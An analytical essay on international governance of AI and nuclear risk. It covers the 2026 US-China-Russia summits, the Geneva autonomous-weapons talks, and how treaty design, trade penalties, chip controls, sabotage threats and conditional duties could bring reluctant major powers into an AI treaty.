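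American, Chinese and Russian officials spent weeks before the Shenzhen summit discussing a joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear command, according to Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian outlet that cited the *South China Morning Post*. Russia was more cautious than the others because formal restrictions could limit its military freedom of action. The declaration that followed did not mention AI, according to Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), which printed the full text.

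The omission is striking because the commitment would have required so little. No government says it wants a computer to decide whether to start a nuclear war, and nobody proposed inspections. None of the three governments has given a reason, but Russian caution may explain it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders, and Russia may not want to discuss how much of that system is automatic.

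### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen summit, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a week of talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting to negotiate rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

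The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so the majority that supported a treaty could not adopt one over other governments' objections. Supporters had to keep weakening the text until no government objected.

Campaigners accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and advocacy groups said most of the obstruction that week came from Russia. These groups wanted a treaty, so they are not neutral, but their accusations are consistent with Russia's earlier refusal to comply with a ban and the American preference for a code of conduct.

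China is less openly opposed. In 2022 it supported a ban on autonomous weapons that have all of five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could vote for such a ban and keep nearly everything it is developing.

The Geneva result also helps to explain Bessent's 20 November announcement. The United States presented human control of major military operations as an achievement in the same week that campaigners accused it of resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. These positions are consistent if it is willing to make a promise to one rival but not to accept a general rule that other countries help to write and interpret.

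### Settled refusal or narrow agreements

One interpretation of this record is that the three powers have a settled policy of refusal and use summits to look cooperative. China rejected three-way nuclear talks during Trump's first term and still does. The United States votes against the General Assembly's resolution on new weapons of mass destruction, and its 2025 proposal to verify the biological weapons ban with AI has not become a plan. *The end of nuclear arms control?* (2025), from the research centre SCEEUS, suggests that a joint Russian and Chinese statement on strategic stability might mark the end of an era. The two governments had blamed the growing risk of nuclear war on other nuclear-armed states, chiefly the United States.

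Votes at the UN also suggest that each power prefers restraint by the others. In 2025 Russia and China voted for a draft resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, and only the United States and Israel opposed it, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The United States plans to put missile interceptors in space, which Xi and Putin criticised at their summit in May 2026. But Russia and China voted against several paragraphs of a Japanese text on nuclear disarmament that the United States supported.

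On a more hopeful interpretation, the powers will accept narrow agreements among themselves while rejecting any general regime. The United States and the Soviet Union made such an agreement in 1972, when they limited their missiles. A current example is the rules that the American and Chinese militaries adopted in 2014 for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. Officers from both sides reviewed how the rules were working at a meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The rules do not limit any weapon, and they have lasted because neither navy wants a collision.

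Even an arrangement this modest can be suspended over an unrelated dispute. China cancelled these maritime talks in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. If China treated the AI incident channel the same way, the channel might be closed during the kind of crisis it is meant for.

The two interpretations lead to different predictions about the next few years.

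| Subject | If refusal is settled policy | If the powers accept narrow agreements |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Officials go on making occasional calls | A permanent system starts working and both sides test it |
| Three-way nuclear dialogue | No meetings, or meetings without results | A small agreement, such as advance notice of missile launches |
| Human control of military AI | It remains a spoken promise | A written text defines which decisions need a human |
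| Autonomous weapons talks in 2028 | No binding rules | No binding rules, or rules that leave the powers' main programmes alone |
| Single framework | All three reject it | All three reject it |

Advance notice of missile launches would be a good first test because it would not require the three countries to agree on the relative sizes of their arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other such notice in 1988, and Russia and China did the same in 2009.

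Events since September fit the prediction of narrow agreements somewhat better. The two governments put senior officials in charge of an AI dialogue and scheduled a second round, which they would have had little reason to do if they did not intend to cooperate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said before the Washington summit that a formal agreement might be "near impossible". But Sacks said the leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging the risks to both countries, and they have now done roughly that.

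But nothing they agreed in those months requires any of the three to give up a weapon or an AI model it wants, or to accept foreign inspections. The evidence would be much stronger if one of them accepted a limit on something it wanted to keep or build. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year there, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). They may spend most of it on trade, because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

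Domestic politics could change the United States' position, though not necessarily in favour of a treaty. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. One Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which is far more than Trump would accept. But the Democratic leader in the Senate, Charles Schumer, called the meeting with Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment". A Democratic Senate might therefore be keener to limit AI but more suspicious of an agreement with Russia. A treaty would also need substantial Republican support, because two-thirds of the senators present must vote for it.

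## What can the other states do if a major power refuses?

Other states cannot require a major power to sign a treaty, but they can change what it gains or loses by staying out. What will work depends on why it refuses. Penalties and rewards can persuade a free rider, which wants the benefits of the treaty without accepting its limits. A state that would join if it trusted its rivals to comply needs a guarantee that they will. Some governments refuse because they doubt the danger is real, and neither approach is likely to persuade them.

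### Deciding when the treaty takes effect

The cheapest guarantee is an entry-into-force clause that delays a government's duties until the states it worries about have ratified too.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban treaty | Any 50 states | 2017 | 2021 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 1993 | 1997 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 22 states, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | 1972 | 1975 |
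| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The same three powers and 40 other states | 1968 | 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states, with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals | 1987 | 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 1998 | 2005 |
| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | 1996 | Not in force |

If a treaty takes effect once a set number of states, whichever they are, have ratified it, no single country has a veto. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft AI treaty that would take effect 60 days after two states had ratified it. Two countries with no AI companies could bring it into force, and its ban on the largest AI systems would then bind only them. But this kind of rule can also put pressure on a major power, because the treaty will start without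 it once enough other states ratify. When the US Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, the convention was about to take effect with or without the United States. If it had required American ratification, the Senate could have waited for years.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention could not take effect until a set number of states and three named powers had ratified them. A country that ratified the NPT in 1968 had no duties under it until both superpowers had ratified. These two treaties took effect sooner than the two that required only a set number of ratifications, but the superpowers had drafted and wanted them, so the clause probably did little to speed them up. Such a clause also lets a named power veto a treaty it dislikes.

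When a treaty can't take effect until certain named states ratify it, each state added to the list is another government that might block it. If each named state is 95% likely to ratify and decides independently, the chance that all of them ratify is 86% with three states, but only 10% with 44, the number named in the test ban treaty.

The Montreal and Kyoto protocols did not name countries that had to ratify before they took effect. They required ratification by countries that together made up a set share of the problem, which for Kyoto was 55% of the emissions it counted. The United States produced about 36% and refused to ratify, so the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which produced about 17%. The United States could not block the protocol alone, but its refusal let Russia ask for something in return. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed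 terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO). An AI treaty could count shares of the world's computing power in the same way. If it required two-thirds of that power, any country with more than a third could block it, and the United States almost certainly has more than a third.

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. It was to take effect only when every country in the region had ratified it and outside powers had made certain promises, but any state could waive these conditions for itself. A first group of countries did so and began to apply the treaty in the late 1960s, although Cuba did not ratify it until 2002. If a new treaty had a similar clause, states that gain from their own restraint could start at once, while those that fear a particular rival could wait for that rival to join.

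### Making it safe to leave

Joining is also less risky for a government that can leave in time if an outsider starts to catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that the NATO countries and China have signed but some weaker states have not. An outsider obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. The members could then leave and resume their own work before the outsider finished.

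The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips during that year.

A major power would find Finke's terms much easier to accept. But a short notice period weakens the guarantee, because a rival could leave just as quickly. The better choice depends on whether members can track chips in other countries. If they can detect an outsider's planned data centre a year in advance, they do not need such a short notice period.

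MIRI's researchers also mention stronger guarantees that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's AI chips, or they could put important data centres in third countries that could seize them if a party withdrew. From the first day, a party that left would risk losing its chips or data centres. But it is hard to imagine either military relying on computers that its main rival could turn off.

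### Restricting trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a treaty that penalized free riding. Under the original trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, each party had to ban imports of the listed ozone-destroying chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect. The parties also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and those that did not object to the list had to ban imports of these products from non-parties.

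The rules were meant to stop companies from moving production to countries outside the protocol, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. They also removed the competitive advantage of staying out, as the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes. A country that refused to join could still make the chemicals, but it had fewer customers as membership grew.

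Suppose a country saves 4 units by staying out of a treaty, but would lose 10 if all its trading partners joined and stopped buying the affected goods. If the loss grows in proportion to membership, the country is better off joining once partners with more than 40% of that trade have joined. Its entry raises the pressure on the next country. But a major power with a huge home market might lose only 3 units even if every other country joined, so it would still be better off outside.

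The restrictions also applied to states that declined some parts of the treaty. UNEP's amended text adds import bans for groups of chemicals that the parties listed later. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* lists two decisions on applying the trade measures to states that had not joined the protocol's London Amendment. Similar measures could make it costly to join a framework convention but decline its most demanding protocol.

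A country that stayed out but obeyed the limits could be exempt from the trade restrictions, and the parties considered this for Colombia in 1992. A similar exemption might suit the United States, where a president could follow a treaty's rules but lack the two-thirds Senate vote needed to join it.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, began with 46 signatories, and every UN member has since ratified it. Its restrictions on trade with non-members, which an OECD paper described as novel, probably helped, but members also offered incentives. Developing countries had extra time to comply, and richer members set up a fund in 1990 to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

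However, the restrictions never had to force an unwilling major power to join. The United States had pushed for the protocol and ratified it in 1988, and American companies expected to sell the substitutes.

### Who could make a major power pay?

A later European attempt to charge foreign airlines for their emissions is a better test. From 2012, the European Union (EU) required airlines flying to and from Europe to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emitted. China barred its airlines from taking part and, according to Airbus, held up orders for European aircraft. The US Congress moved to let the government ban American airlines from complying. In November 2012 the EU gave way and exempted flights to other continents. The EU had a large market and a reasonable environmental case, but it was unwilling to lose those orders or risk a trade war.

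A country can put more pressure on a major power if it controls something that power cannot quickly replace. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which American factories need for electric motors and weapons. Within months, the United States lowered some tariffs and postponed a new export control in exchange for China pausing its newest restrictions. Those were small concessions, and persuading the United States to stop developing advanced AI would take far more pressure. China would also have to accept the same limits.

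Russia is more exposed to trade measures than the United States, but it has still resisted them. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and stopped most trade with it in advanced technology. Russia sold more oil to China and India and kept fighting. Lighter sanctions are unlikely to make a government that accepts such losses to continue a war give up weapons it considers essential to its survival.

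The UN could impose sanctions on every country's behalf, but *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that states with nuclear weapons or a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies. Therefore, only a coalition that includes another major power could credibly put heavy economic pressure on the one that refuses. Such a coalition might persuade a free rider to join, but the target could also see the pressure as an attempt to weaken it and become more determined to stay out.

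### Suspending other treaties

In The Regulatory Review, Kohler proposed that governments add his sanction clause to their agreements on other subjects whenever they amend them. If one party then failed to act against an urgent existential risk, the others could suspend their obligations to it under those agreements. A country that ignored a dangerous laboratory might lose its trade preferences or its airlines' landing rights.

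This would be lawful between states that had accepted the clause, because the Vienna Convention lets parties suspend a treaty as its terms allow. International law already lets a state suspend some duties towards a country that has broken its obligations. But a country that never joined an AI treaty breaks no obligation by training a dangerous model, so its trading partners would need another legal basis for punishing it, which the clause would provide.

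The EU has tried something similar. Since the 1990s it has put human rights clauses in its agreements with other countries, and since 2003 it has also sought clauses on weapons of mass destruction. It has used the human rights clauses mainly against poorer African, Caribbean and Pacific states that depended on its aid.

If a major power refuses the clause, Kohler says the other parties should end the agreement and make a new one without that country. This might work for a minor treaty, but doing it with the WTO's rules would mean abandoning the existing terms of trade with the United States, which would hurt the countries imposing the penalty as well as their target. Kohler also suggests that one major international player could spread the clause by insisting on it in its own agreements. This might bring in smaller states, but it would not help if that player was the one that refused to act.

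The clause could also do harm if governments attached it to the wrong treaties. If a country refuses to regulate AI, other governments should still warn it about nuclear accidents and new diseases, since everyone benefits from those warnings.

The other danger is abuse, because Kohler did not say who would decide that a state had failed to act. A government could call a rival's AI industry an existential risk to escape a trade agreement it disliked. WTO members already have a similar problem with national security claims. In 2018 the United States cited national security to justify tariffs on steel from its allies, and in 2022 it rejected a WTO panel's ruling against the tariffs. Requiring an independent panel to approve each suspension would make abuse harder, but major powers might ignore that panel too.

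### Cutting off AI chips

Governments could also deny outsiders the equipment they need to build advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement under which only participating states could buy the most advanced chips. In return, they would have to track their chips and accept common safeguards. Existing American export controls are a start, but they depend on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

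*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is another version of the MIRI draft, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. It would normally bar parties from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. Parties would also need permission to sell non-parties many ordinary advanced chips, including some used in phones and cars. This penalty would be much larger than the Montreal Protocol's, but chip companies would also lose many more customers.

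Scholefield, Martin and Barten describe a related plan in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). An international body would certify countries that met its safety standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The three writers think this could be a powerful incentive if leading states such as the United States and China adopted it.

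Chip controls could not easily be used against either major AI power, however. The four suppliers could slow American AI by withholding chips and machinery, but all four depend on American military support and need American software and components to make their products. China already faces many of these restrictions and is building its own chip industry in response. Russia has few advanced chips to lose. Chip controls would therefore work best against a smaller country that tried to build a frontier model after the major powers had agreed to stop.

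Even that agreement is difficult because Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. MIRI's researchers suggest copying an existing nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan admits international inspectors without being a party to the NPT.

### Sabotage and force

Both MIRI drafts let parties take "protective actions" when they have credible evidence that any state, including a non-party, is trying to build superintelligence. These could include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, parties would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A state that used force would have to announce its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

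That promise would not bind a state outside the treaty, which could still treat a strike as an act of war. The drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and few governments would accept that training a computer model is one. MIRI's researchers defend the provision as a deterrent, arguing that explicit rules make the threat clearer and reduce the risk that states will misuse force.

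The MIRI researchers take their examples mostly from Iran and Iraq. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea now has them, and the researchers concede that sanctions did not stop its programme.

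Using force against a nuclear-armed state could cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Suppose a rival's AI project carries a 15% risk of global catastrophe and a strike would halve that risk by delaying the project. The strike would lower the total danger only if its chance of starting an equally destructive nuclear war were below about 8%. A government would have to estimate both risks in a crisis, and the strike might persuade the rival to hide its next data centre underground.

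Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the major powers could deter each other without a treaty by threatening to disable any AI project that might give a rival dominance. They would start with cyberattacks, for example by corrupting a model's weights or disrupting a data centre's cooling, and bomb the data centre only if lesser measures failed. The three also want states to build data centres far from cities and make the steps of escalation widely known, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a larger war.

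This is the only method here designed to work against the United States or China directly. It might make a treaty more attractive to a government by persuading it that it could not win a race. But the threat is dangerous when neither side knows how close the other is to success. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that AI could help a country find its opponent's nuclear missiles and submarines, and that faster military decisions leave leaders less time to call each other. A government that already feared for its nuclear weapons might read an attack on its computers as preparation for a first strike. The paper gives the same dangers as reasons to avoid an AI race, so leaving a rival's project alone would not be safe either.

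### Duties that wait for a trigger

A sceptical government might accept a treaty whose most demanding obligation applied only if the danger became clear. Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty of this kind, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to accept audits by government AI safety institutes. If the institutes found a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure its developer paused work on it.

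A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2% would expect to pay for audits and little else. It could sign without admitting that its critics were right, and the same treaty would satisfy a more worried government because the pause was already agreed. Such a treaty directly addresses doubt about the risk, which trade penalties and threats of force cannot do.

The disagreement could return when someone had to decide whether the trigger had been met. Each institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on its own country's models, in which case American officials would judge American models. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. A government that wanted to keep racing could also appoint people who would find the risk acceptable.

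Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing on the evidence in advance. Scholefield and colleagues give the example of a controlled trial testing whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A clear positive result would be hard to dismiss, but such a trial would not detect a model that might escape human control. The treaty would need both the United States and China as members and would rely on each government to enforce the pause on its own companies.

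### Who should join first?

If the major powers agree first, they can settle the assurance problem between themselves and then put pressure on everyone else. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests except underground, began this way. After years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks and opened it to all states. More than 100 signed within months. France and China refused, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the United States and the Soviet Union, which had tested most, stopped their atmospheric tests.

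MIRI's researchers describe a similar path for AI. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, which could include a promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then open secure channels, warn each other before large training runs and test methods of inspection. Binding limits would come later, and other states would join along the way. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up resembles an early step in this process.

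The researchers estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years before another country caught up. An agreement between the two governments would therefore give them enough time to recruit other countries, but those countries would need to join before long.

Other countries may resent terms they did not write. MIRI's November 2025 draft would make the United States and China the first members of the ruling council, give each a veto, and let the council amend the agreement without the other parties' consent. The version on the book's website has a council of 15 members, ten of them elected, that decides by majority. The smaller council fits the distribution of power better and would be easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, though the larger one would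 probably be easier for everybody else.

Willing states could instead start without the major powers and hope that their treaty creates a norm, as supporters of the landmine and nuclear bans did. A reader commenting on Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* suggests that the European Union, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could together try to influence the leading AI powers. Such a group would have more influence if it included the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines. The leading AI companies could ignore a treaty that included none of those countries, even if a hundred states joined it.

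The best order for states to join therefore depends on the technology. Any serious cut in warheads requires Russia and the United States to join first. For advanced AI, the United States and China have to join first, and Russia could join later. Rules for safe pathogen laboratories can start without any major power. Willing governments could begin inspecting each other's laboratories now, which would give the major powers a tested system to join.
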